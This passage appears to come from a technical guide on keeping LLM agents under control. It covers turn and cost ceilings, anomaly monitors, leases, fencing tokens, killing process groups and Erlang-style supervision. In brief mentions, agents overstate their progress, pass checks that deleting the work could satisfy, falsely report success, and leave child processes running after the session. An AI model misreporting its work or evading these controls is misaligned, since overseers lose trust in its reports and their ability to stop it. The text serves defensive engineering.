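### Ceilings on turns, time and money

A ceiling ends a run at a fixed limit whatever the agent is doing, so it also stops loops that no detector recognizes. Default turn limits vary widely. According to Khan and Khan, LangGraph, a framework for building agents, stops after 25 steps. Barbaste and colleagues found default limits of 90 turns in Hermes and 100 in Gemini CLI, and none in OpenCode or Pi.

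The number of turns is a poor measure of cost, because the harness sends the whole history to the model at every turn. Suppose a run starts with 20,000 tokens of instructions and each turn adds 1,000. The first ten turns then use 245,000 input tokens, while a hundred turns use 6.95 million, or 28 times as many. Providers charge less for text that the model has recently processed, which reduces the difference in cost but does not eliminate it. The coding agent Mistral Vibe can therefore limit a session's price and total tokens as well as its turns. Mini-SWE-agent, a research harness with a core of about 100 lines, has limits on steps, cost and time, and also stops after a set number of badly formatted replies in a row.

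One limit rarely suits all tasks. In the runs that Li and colleagues examined, failures on the plotting library Matplotlib took 45 turns, compared with 20 for successes. On Sphinx, a tool for writing documentation, the figures were 36 and 31. A limit of 40 turns would separate the typical failure from the typical success on Matplotlib, but it would let the typical Sphinx failure run to its end. Their controller instead calculates a turn budget for each project from its own history:

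budget = β × (a high percentile of the turns in earlier successful runs), with β greater than 1.

If 90% of successful runs took at most 30 turns and β were 1.5, the budget would be 45 turns. The model reviews any run that exceeds its budget, but the controller does not stop a run for that reason alone.

If the harness checks the limit only between attempts at a task, one long attempt can exceed it by any amount. *Bounded Loops* (Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj, 2026) describes a harness that enforces the budget during each attempt and reserves part of it so that a run that hits the limit can still leave a written handoff. Hermes similarly gives the model one last call to summarize its work when its turns run out.

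Limits on individual steps may not limit the whole job. Suppose one agent writes code, another tests it, and a failed test sends the work back to the writer with a fresh set of attempts. Each agent stays within its own limit, but the two can pass the work back and forth forever. Bhardwaj and colleagues prove that such a job must end if, among other conditions, all its steps share a single limit on how often work can go back. If step v may make m(v) attempts each time and work may go back R times in total, then

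total attempts ≤ (R + 1) × the sum of m(v) over all steps.

If a job has three steps, with up to four attempts at each and two returns allowed, it ends after at most 36 attempts. An operator can calculate this limit before the run starts.

### Monitors that learn what healthy runs look like

Developers can train a monitor on healthy runs and have it report anything unusual, instead of writing rules for each kind of loop. *Real-Time Detection and Repair of LLM Agent Failures* (Dubey, 2026) describes a monitor built this way and tests it on 2,823 agent runs from three agent frameworks, three small open models and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash.

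The monitor turns each step into a list of numbers that describe the text, the tool used, the time taken, any error, and how certain the model was of its words. A small neural network, trained only on healthy runs, predicts the numbers for the next step. The monitor measures how far the prediction was off and adds this surprise to a running total:

new total = max(0, old total + surprise − allowance).

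The allowance keeps ordinary variation from building up. Suppose the allowance is 1 and the alarm sounds when the total exceeds 5. A single step with a surprise of 4 raises the total from 0 to 3, and three ordinary steps with a surprise of 0 bring it back down. If every step has a surprise of 2, the total grows by 1 each time and the alarm sounds at the sixth step. The monitor can detect a slow drift even when no single step would set off the alarm.

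Loops were among the failures the detector caught best. It found between 48% and 100% of them, depending on the collection of runs. It took less than a millisecond per step, a tiny fraction of the time needed to ask another model. It worked equally well without data on the model's certainty, which many providers do not reveal.

The monitor's main weakness is that its baseline for a healthy run depends on the model. When Dubey calibrated the monitor on runs by Qwen 2.5 and applied it to Llama 3.1 with the same tasks and tools, it raised a false alarm in 75% of healthy runs. Its AUROC, the probability that it rates a random failed run as more suspicious than a random healthy one, was 0.527, where 0.5 is chance. Recalibrating it on healthy Llama runs raised the AUROC to 0.885. A team that switches models, as agent developers now do every few months, would therefore need to collect new healthy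 runs before it could trust the alarms again.

Dubey also caused most of the failures deliberately, for example by making a tool return corrupted data. On failures that arose naturally, the monitor ranked runs no better than chance unless Dubey recalibrated it. Because the monitor needs time to gather evidence, it does best when a run continues for at least nine steps after the fault begins, which a looping run usually does.

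### Whether stall detectors help agents finish their tasks

Most studies of loop detectors measure loops or costs, although users care more about finished work. *Same Model, Different Harness* (Lewis, 2026) compared two configurations of one harness on 169 programming tasks, using the same open model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. The agent solved 43 tasks in the basic configuration and 72 in the extended one.

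The extended configuration includes a stall detector, which checks for patterns such as a command that keeps failing or repeated reading without an edit. In one run, the agent repeated an earlier call after seven turns without having changed any source code. The harness sent it a message to stop repeating itself and change its approach.

But the extended configuration also shortened old tool results when the context filled up and corrected or blocked certain commands. Lewis tested these changes only together, so the experiment cannot show how much of the gain came from the detector.

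The details suggest that much of the improvement came from the shortened results. The model had a context of only 20,480 tokens, and the basic configuration ended a run as soon as its history no longer fitted. When Lewis repeated the comparison with a context of 262,144 tokens, the two configurations solved similar numbers of tasks, even though one still included the stall detector. However, the experiments by Chen, Singh and colleagues indicate that agents may loop less when they can keep their full history, so there may have been fewer loops to detect. Settling the question would require running the same tasks with and without the detector while keeping everything else the same.

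### Agents as judges of their own progress

A harness could prompt the agent to report whether it is making progress. *When Do Agent Loops Mistake Stagnation for Progress?* (Park and Choi, 2026) tested how reliable such reports are. An agent repeatedly revised its work to make it more successful with simulated users, and a simulator that the agent could not access measured the true effect of each change.

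The agent reported an improvement in all 54 cycles, but in 56% of them the measured result stayed the same or got worse. When the harness used the agent's approval to decide which changes to keep, it kept all of them, and later changes undid 19% of the best result the agent had reached.

A separate judge did not solve the problem. Park and Choi gave a strong model the full text of the work, each change and its own earlier verdicts. Of the changes it accepted, 44% made the real result worse, and it rejected 38% of the real improvements. The same judge made no such mistakes on a task where the work itself showed whether it was correct. It struggled with the first task because nothing in the text showed how the users would react.

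The experiment was a pilot with one agent, so the percentages may not hold elsewhere, but the distinction is still useful for choosing a check. In issue 5629, a harness could have compared the file before and after each edit. Several attempted edits with no change to the file would have been strong evidence of a loop, however the agent worded its calls or described its progress. For an agent that tries to attract visitors to a website, the harness has to fetch the visitor numbers itself.

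A simple calculation can outperform a learned monitor. Dubey compared the monitor with a program that recalculated the total in an agent's answer from the tool results the agent had received. The program caught 60% of the failed runs and raised no false alarms in 63 healthy ones, while the monitor caught 54% and raised false alarms in 17%. The program caught 96% when it also checked that the agent had made every required call. It needed no recalibration for a new model, but it works only for tasks whose answers a program can recalculate.

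In Bhardwaj and colleagues' harness, a step is complete only when a separate check accepts the result, and the agent cannot alter the check or replace it with its own claim of success. Some checks were faulty. In their catalogue of agent loops, the researchers found 47 that could pass even when the work to be examined was missing, so an agent could have satisfied them by deleting its work. After repairs, the checks caught all 209 deliberately damaged results in the test set, but they accepted 23.3% of results damaged in new ways.

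## Reaching a safe state when the agent can no longer act

An agent that has crashed or stalled can't close its files, hand back its tasks or undo a half-finished change, so a shutdown plan that needs a final action from the agent will fail. The system has to enter a safe state automatically when the agent stops responding.

Someone has to decide in advance what it means when an agent stops sending records. Gosmar and colleagues point out that in an ordinary monitoring system, a missing record can mean that nothing happened, that the system kept only a sample of its records, or that the agent died. Their protocol removes this doubt by having each agent declare how often it will send heartbeats, so that every server interprets their absence the same way. A safe-state mechanism also specifies what to do when the heartbeats stop.

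### Dead man's switches

A dead man's switch is a device that acts when an expected signal stops. On many trains, the driver must press a pedal or button at intervals. If the driver misses a press, an alarm sounds. If the driver still doesn't respond, for example because they have fainted, the brakes come on automatically.

A drone that loses its radio link to the pilot has to act on its own, so it follows a lost-link procedure chosen before takeoff, such as flying back to its starting point or landing where it is. Agents can need two safeguards. Other systems should react when an agent goes silent, and a harness that loses contact with its supervisor should stop on its own.

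MQTT, a messaging protocol common in sensors and household devices, has a dead man's switch in the form of a "last will" message. Under the OASIS standard for version 5, it works as follows:

1. When a client connects, it gives the server a will message and declares a keep-alive interval.
2. The client must send something at least once per interval.
3. If the server receives nothing for one and a half intervals, it closes the connection.
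4. The server then publishes the will message to all subscribers, unless the client reconnects within an optional delay.

A client that disconnects normally cancels its will. A harness could set the will to a message such as "agent 17 is gone, release its tasks". With a keep-alive interval of 10 seconds and a delay of 30 seconds, the message would go out 45 seconds after the client's last signal.

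The settings are easy to get wrong. The server publishes the will when the delay ends or when the client's session ends, whichever comes first, and by default the session ends as soon as the connection closes. Unless the harness also sets a longer session, the 30-second delay has no effect and the message goes out after 15 seconds. A keep-alive value of 0 turns off the timeout. If the server fails, it may not publish the message until it restarts. The message also does not stop anything by itself, so another program has to receive it and act.

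### Why a stopped program differs from a stopped car

The SAE J3016 standard for self-driving cars uses the term "minimal risk condition" for the state a vehicle should reach when it can't continue. The Automated Driving Behaviors Consortium's *Minimal Risk Condition Behaviors* (2019) describes it as a condition to which a user or the driving system may bring the vehicle to reduce the risk of a crash when a trip cannot or should not be completed. A commentary from the Stanford Center for Internet and Society (2022) describes it more simply as where the vehicle stops and what it does while stopped.

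The right way to stop depends on the location and the fault. In an example from BSI's *Minimal risk condition*, a car with a minor sensor fault on a highway may pull over to the hard shoulder and switch on its hazard lights, while a slow city shuttle with a damaged forward sensor might halt immediately. Under proposed United Nations guidance, summarized in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document*, the vehicle should end up fully stopped with the parking brake on, but how it reaches that state can vary.

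The comparison with agents fails in two ways. A car normally reaches its minimal risk condition because a driver or driving system can still steer it there, but a crashed agent can't take any action to reach a safe state. A stopped agent may also leave other systems half changed, unlike a parked car, which is at rest. For example, if an agent moving an online shop to a new server crashes after redirecting the customers but before copying the latest orders, customers will be using a shop that is missing those orders.

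Reaching a safe state therefore requires ending the agent's ability to change things and dealing with the changes it left unfinished.

### Leases

A lease ends an agent's power to act without anyone having to reach the agent. Gray and Cheriton (1989), in *Leases*, proposed the idea for computers that keep local copies of files from a shared server. A lease, as they define it, gives its holder certain rights over something, such as a file, until a set time. In their example, the lease lasts 10 seconds:

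1. **Grant.** A workstation fetches a program file, and the server adds a 10-second lease. The server promises not to let anyone change the file during that time without the workstation's approval.
2. **Use.** Five seconds later, the workstation runs the program again from its local copy, without contacting the server.
3. **Renewal.** After 10 seconds, the workstation must ask the server to extend the lease before it uses the copy again.
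4. **Expiry.** When somebody wants to install a new version, the server asks every leaseholder for approval. If one doesn't answer, the server waits until that holder's lease runs out and then installs the new version.

The server waits at most 10 seconds whether the silent workstation has crashed, has lost its connection or is just slow, so it doesn't need to find out which. A lock without a time limit would leave the file blocked until a person intervened.

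The server can crash too, and may lose its record of the leases it has granted. In Gray and Cheriton's simplest remedy, the server stores only the longest term it has ever granted, and after a restart it waits that long before allowing any change.

The scheme depends on clocks. The holder has to stop relying on the lease before the server considers it expired, so it must count a shorter term than the server does:

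holder's term = max(0, server's term − (travel time + 2 × processing time) − clock allowance).

The holder of a 60-second lease can rely on it for 58.93 seconds, after subtracting 0.05 seconds for message travel, 0.01 seconds for processing at each end and an allowance of one second. If the server sends the term as a duration, the two clocks need to run at nearly the same speed but don't need to show the same time of day. *The Redlock Algorithm*, a guide to a locking method for the Redis database, gives a typical allowance of 1% to 2% of the term, or 0.6 to 1.2 seconds here.

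A fast server clock or a slow holder clock is dangerous because the server may reassign the resource before the lease expires on the holder's clock. The opposite errors only cause unnecessary renewals.

A short lease limits the delay after a crash, but the holder has to renew it more often. In Gray and Cheriton's measurements of programmers' file use, a 10-second lease cut the messages needed to keep cached files consistent to 10% of the number without leases. The server's total traffic was only 4.5% higher than with leases that never expired, so a longer lease would have helped little. Renewals are also unlikely to add much load with agents. If 1,000 agents each renew a 60-second lease every 20 seconds, the server handles 50 requests a second. An agent can then miss two renewals in a row and keep its lease, provided the third arrives just before the lease expires.

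Gray and Cheriton mention that a client can renew its leases before it needs them, but that an idle client will then keep renewing leases it isn't using. This is a serious problem for agents, because a hung agent can hold its task forever if a background thread renews the lease on a timer. The harness should renew the lease only if the agent has made progress within a time limit that suits the current step.

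### The holder that wakes up too late

A lease holder should stop when its lease expires, but it may not notice in time. *How to do distributed locking* (Kleppmann, 2016) describes a program that takes a lease on a file, reads it, and then freezes before writing its change. The programming language's memory management, a slow disk or an overloaded processor may cause the freeze. When the program resumes, its lease has expired and another program is using the file, but the first program continues from where it stopped and writes its change.

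Checking the lease just before a write doesn't prevent the write from arriving after the lease expires, because the program can freeze between the check and the write. Even if the program never froze, the network could delay the request. Kleppmann cites an incident at GitHub in which packets took about 90 seconds to arrive, which is longer than many leases last.

The remedy is a fencing token, a number that rises each time the lock service grants a new lease. The holder sends its token with every request, and the storage rejects any request whose token is lower than the highest it has seen. Kleppmann's example uses tokens 33 and 34. With two agents and a 60-second lease, it could go like this:

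| Time | Event | Highest token seen by the storage |
|---|---|---|
| 0 s | Agent A gets a lease with token 33 and reads the file | 33 |
| 20 s | The cloud provider pauses A's virtual machine | 33 |
| 60 s | A's lease expires | 33 |
| 61 s | Agent B gets a lease with token 34 and reads the file | 34 |
| 80 s | A resumes and sends its change with token 33; the storage rejects it | 34 |
| 90 s | B sends its change with token 34; the storage accepts it | 34 |

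Kleppmann advises using tokens for every access to the resource, including reads. In the table's example, if the storage checked tokens only on writes, it would not have received token 34 by second 80 and would accept A's change. B would then overwrite the file with a version based on what it had read at second 61, and A's change would be lost without an error.

With fencing, the result doesn't depend on clocks or pauses, but the token numbers must always rise, even if the lock service crashes, and the resource must check them. An email service or an ordinary website won't check them, so a harness can send requests to these services through a gateway that checks the token first. A request may still arrive late after passing the gateway, but this gap is much smaller than one that spans a whole model call.

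Kleppmann wrote the article to criticize Redlock, in which a client must obtain a lock from a majority of several Redis servers. Suppose client 1 holds the lock on servers A, B and C out of five, and the clock on C jumps forward. C releases the lock early, client 2 obtains C, D and E, and both clients now have a majority. This is the fast server clock that Gray and Cheriton warned about. Redlock also generates random values instead of rising numbers, so it has no fencing tokens. The creator of Redis, antirez (2016), defended the algorithm in a reply. He and Kleppmann still disagree about how safe it is in practice, but according to *The Redlock Algorithm*, both accept that fencing tokens give stronger guarantees where the resource supports them.

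How much this matters depends on what the lock is for. Kleppmann distinguishes locks that prevent wasted work from locks that prevent damage. If a lock fails and two agents research the same question, the owner pays for the work twice. If they edit the same customer database, the data may end up wrong. Only the risk of damage justifies the extra mechanisms.

### Leases on credentials, resources and tasks

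Credentials that expire after a few minutes are leases on the ability to act. Killing an agent doesn't stop a background process that survives with a copy of the agent's password or access key, but the copy stops working when the credential expires. *Beyond Single-Use Tokens* (2026) describes a design in which a program called the executor checks that an authorization is still valid before each protected action. When one agent delegates to another, it can pass on an authorization that expires sooner than its own. An operator can revoke an authorization only until the executor has prepared the call, because after that the action may already be under way.

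The expiry of an agent's permission can't recall an action the agent has already sent. *Fault-Tolerant Budget Conservation in Distributed Multi-Agent Delegation* (2026) therefore uses a fencing number to shut out the permission's old holder, but never as evidence that the holder's last action didn't happen. If an agent's permission to make payments expires at noon, somebody still has to find out whether the payment it sent at 11:59 went through.

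Resources such as files, locks and network ports can have leases too. *LeaseGuard* (2026) adds a program that checks an agent's chosen actions before they run. The checker first works out which resource each name refers to, so an agent can't avoid a lease by using another name for the same file. A destructive action against another task's healthy process needs a specific override. If the process holding a lease is unhealthy, the checker treats the lease as stale and no longer lets it block others.

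This frees resources sooner than waiting for expiry, but it brings back false suspicion. A holder that looked unhealthy may only have been slow, and could act at the same time as its successor. The resource would still need fencing tokens to be safe.

Lease length is harder to choose for agents than for file caches, because a model can take a long time to write. In the system described by *Token Coherence* (2026), an agent that wants to change a shared document gets a write lease of 30 seconds by default. If the model takes 45 seconds to generate its text, the lease runs out first and the system discards a valid change. The experiment's designers had not foreseen this. A longer lease would help, but a crashed agent would then block the document for longer. Alternatively, the agent can write the text first and take the lease only to save it, provided that the system checks whether the document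 has changed in the meantime.

**Task assignments** work similarly. In Foojay's *When an agent dies after saying yes* (2026), the developer Mauro Mura describes a manager program that assigns jobs to workers. If a worker accepts a job and then dies, the manager receives neither a result nor an error, so it gives each job a deadline of twice the worker's own estimate plus 30 seconds. A job estimated at 2 seconds gets 34 seconds, and one estimated at 10 minutes gets 20.5 minutes.

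Mura found that where the deadline was stored mattered more than the formula. The manager keeps the deadline in a database, so it survives if the manager restarts. Once a second, the manager checks for overdue jobs and offers them to other workers. At first, a restarted manager ran this check before reading the results that had arrived while it was down, so it gave out finished jobs again. Mura added a five-second pause at startup, which prevents most of these errors.

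A worker that the manager has given up on can still send a late answer. Each assignment therefore has an attempt number, which serves as a fencing token. If worker A received attempt 1 and worker B later received attempt 2, the database accepts only a result from B with the number 2, and it rejects A's result even if that result is correct and arrives first.

*Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (Jarmak, 2026) makes the same point under the heading "A lease is not write authority". In its example, the old worker is still alive and has done nothing wrong, since nobody told it that it had lost the job. Only a check at the target can stop its outdated change. A current number only gives the new worker the right to submit its work to the normal tests, which the work may still fail.

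### Ending the process and everything it started

An agent's process can still use up memory, hold network connections and change local files after its leases have expired. On Linux and macOS, the supervisor (the process that watches the agent) usually ends it by first sending SIGTERM, a request to exit that the program can catch to save its work. If the program is still running after a grace period, the supervisor sends SIGKILL, a forced kill that no program can catch or ignore.

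Since a hung harness often can't respond to the polite signal, the grace period mainly benefits healthy agents that the supervisor suspected by mistake.

A forced kill ends one process, but agents constantly start others. A shell command may start a build tool, which starts a compiler. Codex issue 4337, one of the hangs in the study by Chen and colleagues, shows what happens if the harness forgets them:

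1. The model asked for an ordinary shell command, and the harness ran it inside a shell process.
2. The command started a child process and then exceeded its time limit.
3. The harness killed the shell process but not the child.
4. The child still held the pipe through which the harness read the command's output.
5. The harness waited for the pipe to close, which never happened, and Codex went on displaying that it was working.

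The agent hung even though the timeout had worked. Five of the seven Codex hangs in the study came from valid actions like this one that the harness couldn't properly coordinate, end or recover from.

The standard remedy is a process group, a set of processes that can receive a signal together. A November 7, 2025 change to Codex starts each shell command in its own group and kills the whole group on a timeout (OpenAI, *codex-core*, 2025). Before the change, an agent that started the development server for the web framework Next.js got stuck until a person intervened, because that server runs until stopped. The GitHub user Electroid then reported that another part of Codex still killed only the direct child, and proposed the same fix for issue 4337.

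An automated review of that proposal found that a late kill could terminate an unrelated program. The operating system reuses process IDs, so if the harness still holds the ID of a command that has ended, that ID may now belong to another program. The harness has to discard the ID before the operating system can reuse it.

A process can also leave its group. OpenAI's *Avoid hang when tool's process spawns grandchild that shares stderr/stdout* adds a second safeguard for this case. After a command ends, Codex waits at most two seconds for each of the command's two output pipes to close, then continues without the output. The test starts a process that sleeps for 60 seconds in a new session, outside the group, and passes only if Codex continues within nine seconds.

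The safeguard frees the harness but leaves the escaped process running, and the test has to kill it separately at the end. The harness can stop such processes by running the agent's tools in a container or virtual machine and shutting down the whole environment. This doesn't stop work on other machines, such as a cloud job that the agent started earlier.

Sending the kill signal doesn't prove that anything has ended, because the system call only posts the signal, according to a jmmv.dev article about the build tool Bazel (2019). A supervisor should check that the old processes are gone before it starts a replacement. Sample code from OpenAI for running shell commands does this by querying the system for any process that still exists in the group.

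If the harness dies, it can't kill its tools. Linux lets a program ask to receive a signal when its parent dies, and the agent tool in Docs.rs' *zagens-cli 0.8.1* uses this as a backup for crashes that skip its normal cleanup. The setting covers only the direct child, not processes that the child starts. *zagens-cli 0.8.1* states that macOS and Windows have no equivalent. However, a Windows program can put its children in a "job object" that ends them when the program dies.

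### Cleanup without the agent

A database can automatically undo an agent's unfinished work if the agent makes its changes in a transaction, which is a group of changes that take effect together or not at all. If the agent's connection closes before the transaction is complete, the database discards the changes. For example, an agent that crashes halfway through moving stock between two warehouses leaves both totals as they were.

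A hang during a database transaction is more troublesome than a crash because the connection stays open, leaving the transaction unfinished and its locks in place, which may block other users. PostgreSQL can end sessions that sit idle in the middle of a transaction, but this setting is off by default. It is safer for the harness to collect the agent's changes and apply them in one short transaction, so that it holds no locks while waiting for a model to reply.

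Temporary resources can have an expiry time from the start. An example in OpenAI's documentation for its hosted shell creates a container that expires 20 minutes after its last activity. Suppose an agent rents a test server for $3 an hour and crashes at six on a Friday evening. If nobody notices until six on Monday morning, the server costs another $180. With a 20-minute expiry, it costs another $1. Any files on the server disappear when it expires, so the agent has to save its results elsewhere as it works.

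Other changes stay in place until something reverses them. In an earlier example, an agent renamed its own account "Alex Turner", and the false name remained after the run. The harness could have prepared for this by registering a cleanup step in advance:

1. Before the rename, the harness stores the old name and an instruction to restore it, on a machine that the agent can't change.
2. The harness carries out the rename.
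3. If the run ends normally and the change should stay, the harness deletes the instruction.
4. If the agent goes silent, a separate program waits until the agent's leases have expired and then carries out the remaining instructions, latest first.

The harness has to store the instruction for reversing a change before making the change, because a crash in between could leave a change that nobody knows how to reverse. The cleanup program may therefore find an instruction to reverse a change that never happened. It should check that the account has the name the agent gave it, and do nothing if it doesn't. This check also prevents it from overwriting a correction that a person has made in the meantime.

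Cleanup also has to wait until the agent's authority has ended, because a slow agent might otherwise repeat the change that the cleanup program has just reversed. Some actions can't be reversed, such as sending an email that a customer has already read. For these, the program can only stop further messages and give a person a list of those already sent.

### How long an agent can keep acting

These mechanisms make it possible to calculate how long a silent agent can keep its power to act. Suppose the supervisor waits 25 seconds after the last heartbeat, as in the Agent Status Protocol's example settings, and then allows a 30-second grace period. The forced kill comes after

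25 + 30 = 55 seconds.

The supervisor's signal arrives only if the supervisor is running and can reach the agent's machine. If the supervisor has crashed or a network fault separates the two, an agent with a 60-second lease still loses its authority within 60 seconds of the last renewal, because the lease expires without any message.

If the agent hangs while its harness keeps sending heartbeats, both times are much longer. Suppose the supervisor allows 600 seconds without progress, and the harness stops renewing the lease at the same point:

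| Failure | Supervisor can reach the agent | Supervisor is down or cut off |
|---|---|---|
| Heartbeats and renewals stop | 55 s | 60 s |
| The agent hangs but its harness keeps running | 630 s | 660 s |

A lease limits only actions whose targets check it. It doesn't stop an agent from filling its own disk, and it can't recall a request already sent. An operator who starts a replacement after 60 seconds therefore still needs fencing tokens to reject the old agent's late requests.

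Leases can also stop healthy agents. If the lease service is down for two minutes, every agent with a 60-second lease loses its authority. A harness can lose less work by pausing the agent when its lease expires instead of ending the run. When the service returns, the harness can request a new lease with a higher token, check whether anything has changed, and continue with the agent's context intact.

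### When stopping does harm

Stopping an agent partway through a task can be more dangerous than letting it finish. A drone that lands as soon as it loses its link may come down in a lake, and an agent that stops halfway through replacing a company's passwords may lock out half the staff. A single rule, such as "kill everything after 55 seconds", doesn't distinguish these tasks from ones that are safer to interrupt, such as reading documents.

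The answer is to declare a safe state for each type of step before it begins, much as the right way to stop a car depends on the road and the fault. For an agent, the declarations might look like this:

| Step | What to do if the agent goes silent |
|---|---|
| Reading and analysis | Stop at once |
| Editing code in a separate copy | Stop and keep the copy |
| Changing a database in one transaction | Stop and let the database discard the changes |
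| Sending 5,000 emails | Send no more, and keep a list of those already sent |
| Replacing passwords | Keep the old ones valid until all the new ones work |
| Adjusting a cooling system | Hand control to a simple thermostat |

The last two examples need preparation, because the old passwords must still exist and the thermostat must already be connected. If nobody can name a safe state for a step, the agent probably shouldn't perform it alone. An ordinary program with a fixed procedure could carry it out instead, and would finish even if the agent that requested it had stopped.

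Tool builders should write these declarations, since a model that misunderstands its task may also misjudge how to abandon it. They can't foresee every command an agent will run, so they need a default for unknown ones. LeaseGuard refuses any operation it doesn't recognize, which is cautious but could block much of an agent's useful work in an open-ended shell. A team might instead allow unknown commands inside a disposable sandbox and refuse them elsewhere.

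The harness can also avoid starting a step it may not be able to finish. If a software update takes 40 seconds and the lease has 25 left, the harness should renew the lease first.

A safe state may become unsafe if it lasts too long. A shop that shows a maintenance page for ten minutes loses a few orders, but it may lose its customers if the page stays up for a week. Leaving old passwords valid is useful for an hour but a security risk after a month. Each declaration therefore needs its own time limit and the name of a person to call when it runs out.

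## Supervision trees and restart limits

After a failed agent stops, something has to decide whether to restart it, which other agents to restart with it, and when to give up. Erlang, a programming language Ericsson developed for telephone switches, leaves these decisions to supervisors, which are processes that only start, watch, stop and restart other processes. Armstrong (2003), one of Erlang's creators, explained the reasoning in the doctoral thesis *Making Reliable Distributed Systems in the Presence of Software Errors*.

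### Let it crash

An Erlang program consists of many small processes that share no memory and interact only by sending messages, so a process that crashes cannot corrupt another's data.

Two processes can also be linked. When one fails, the other receives an exit signal that includes the reason. By default, this signal ends the second process too, but a supervisor receives it as an ordinary message and can respond. A monitor is a one-way version of a link. The observer receives a message when the other process ends, but the other process is unaffected if the observer ends.

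If a whole machine fails, the Erlang system on the surviving machine creates the exit message, so the same code handles a crashed process and a crashed computer. In this case the message shows only that the other machine stopped responding, as with any missed heartbeat, so a broken network connection can produce it too.

Armstrong divides processes into workers, which do the job, and supervisors, which deal with errors. The rule for workers is "let it crash". In one of his examples, a program that translates the instructions "load" and "store" into machine code receives "jump", which its specification does not mention. The worker should stop with an error, because no sensible response exists. Armstrong complains that many programmers treat such gaps as a chance for "creative guess-work".

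Because language models guess by design, an agent usually tries another approach when a tool returns something unexpected. This is much of what makes agents useful, but an agent may also carry on with a bad guess where an Erlang worker would have crashed. The harness can still follow Armstrong's rule, for example by exiting with an error when a saved file is damaged instead of passing the damaged text to the model.

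A supervisor responds only to exits, so it does nothing about a hung agent until something ends the process. Armstrong's remedy for endless loops is to set a time limit for a function and raise an error if it runs longer. A stall detector can do the same for agents by ending the run, and the supervisor then treats the stall like any other crash.

*Springdrift* (2026) describes an agent runtime that uses Erlang's supervisors in this way. During a 23-day deployment, the runtime recovered from 714 timeouts, about 31 a day, and from several crashes without manual intervention. These figures don't measure how many of the agents' tasks succeeded.

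### What a supervisor needs to know about each child

A supervisor's children are the processes directly below it, which may be workers or other supervisors. OTP, Erlang's standard set of libraries, includes a ready-made supervisor. According to Erlang/OTP's *Supervisor Behaviour*, the developer gives it a specification for each child, with a command to start the child and one of three restart types:

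- The supervisor always restarts a **permanent** child.
- It restarts a **transient** child only after an abnormal exit.
- It never restarts a **temporary** child.

The default is permanent, which suits a server but would make an agent repeat a finished task. Transient is better for most agents. Temporary suits an agent whose work is unsafe to repeat, such as one that sends invoices.

A supervisor restarts a transient child only if it exits abnormally. An agent that falsely reports success exits normally, so the supervisor does not restart it. The harness should therefore check the agent's result before exiting, and exit with an error if the check fails.

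The specification also sets a shutdown time, 5 seconds by default for a worker. The supervisor sends the child a request to stop, waits that long, and then kills it. A developer can also choose an immediate kill or an unlimited wait. An unlimited wait gives a child supervisor time to stop its own children, but a hung agent with this setting could keep the whole system from shutting down.

An ordinary supervisor stops its children one at a time, in reverse start order. If 100 agents have hung, stopping them at 5 seconds each takes 500 seconds, or more than eight minutes. OTP also has a supervisor for many copies of the same process, which stops them in parallel and would need about 5 seconds.

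An OTP supervisor cannot do anything else while it starts or stops a child. Supervision libraries for other languages often remove this restriction to keep the supervisor responsive, but *Supervision Without Blocking* (2026) points out that some of OTP's guarantees depend on it. For instance, an OTP supervisor that is restarting a group doesn't handle a second crash until the restart finishes, so two restarts of the same group cannot overlap.

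The paper also finds that some of OTP's guarantees about forcing a process to stop are impossible in systems with cooperative scheduling, where each task runs until it gives up control. Python's asynchronous functions work this way, so a supervisor written with them can ask an agent to stop but cannot force it to if the agent's code never gives up control. A Python harness therefore needs to run each agent in a separate operating-system process, which the supervisor can kill along with everything the agent started.

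### Three restart strategies

When one child fails, the others may depend on it. Suppose a team has three agents, which the supervisor starts in this order: a planner that divides up the task, a browser that collects documentation from websites, and a tester that checks code against that documentation. OTP's three main strategies restart different members of the team:

| Agent that crashes | one_for_one | rest_for_one | one_for_all |
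|---|---|---|---|
| Planner | Planner | All three | All three |
| Browser | Browser | Browser and tester | All three |
| Tester | Tester | Tester | All three |

Under **one_for_one**, the supervisor restarts only the agent that failed. If the browser crashes, the planner and tester keep their contexts. But the planner may be waiting for an answer to a request that only the old browser received. The planner needs a time limit on the request, or a monitor on the browser, so that it can resend the request.

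Under **rest_for_one**, the supervisor also restarts every agent it started after the failed one. When the browser crashes, the tester restarts too, in case it was relying on a half-finished download. The planner keeps running. This works only if the developer lists each agent after the ones it depends on.

Under **one_for_all**, the supervisor stops the tester and then the planner, and restarts all three. Armstrong recommends this for processes that can succeed only together. *Fluid Structure, Rigid Record* (2026), a proposed design for organizations of agents, limits it to agents with inseparable shared state.

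Restarting an Erlang process usually wastes almost nothing, but restarting an agent may waste hours of paid work. Suppose the planner has used $12 of model calls since its last saved state, the browser $3 and the tester $5. A browser crash then wastes $3 under one_for_one, $8 under rest_for_one and $20 under one_for_all. Sending the tester a message about the lost download may be cheaper than restarting it.

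OTP can also shut a team down when its work is done. The developer marks the planner as a "significant" child, and when the planner finishes, the supervisor stops the browser and tester and then itself. Otherwise, helpers could keep running after the task ends.

### When a supervisor gives up

To prevent endless restarts, an OTP supervisor has a limit called the restart intensity. The developer sets a number of restarts and a period in seconds. Whenever a child crashes and is due for a restart, the supervisor does the following:

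1. It records the time of the crash.
2. It discards any recorded times older than the period.
3. If the number of times left is within the limit, it restarts the child.
4. If the number exceeds the limit, it stops all its children and then itself.

By default, the limit is one restart in five seconds. Three crashes might go like this:

| Time of crash | Crashes in the last 5 seconds | Response |
|---|---|---|
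| 0 s | 1 | Restart |
| 8 s | 1 | Restart |
| 11 s | 2 | Stop all children and the supervisor |

The supervisor above then restarts the whole group or gives up as well. Erlang/OTP's *Supervision Principles*, from an early version of the manual, explains that a level that can't correct an error eventually passes it up in the hope that a higher level can. Restarting the whole group may clear a fault that restarting one process did not, such as a damaged cache that several processes share.

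Restart limits multiply across levels. In the manual's example, two levels that each allow ten restarts allow 100 in total, which the manual calls "probably excessive". At $4 an attempt, those restarts would cost $400. The manual suggests allowing at most three restarts at the top level.

The restart count covers all of a supervisor's children. If the planner crashes at 8 seconds and the tester at 11, the supervisor shuts down, although each has failed only once. An outage at the model provider could crash dozens of unrelated agents within five seconds, and their shared supervisor would then stop the healthy ones too. A harness can avoid this by pausing during an outage instead of exiting.

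In OTP, a failed agent team can be mistaken for a finished one, because a supervisor that exceeds its restart limit exits with the reason "shutdown", which counts as a normal exit. If the developer made that supervisor a transient child, the supervisor above it does not restart it, and the failure goes no further up the tree. A developer may well choose transient for a team that shuts itself down when it finishes, because the manual advises against making such a team permanent, which would cause it to restart. The team should then record its result somewhere other than its exit reason.

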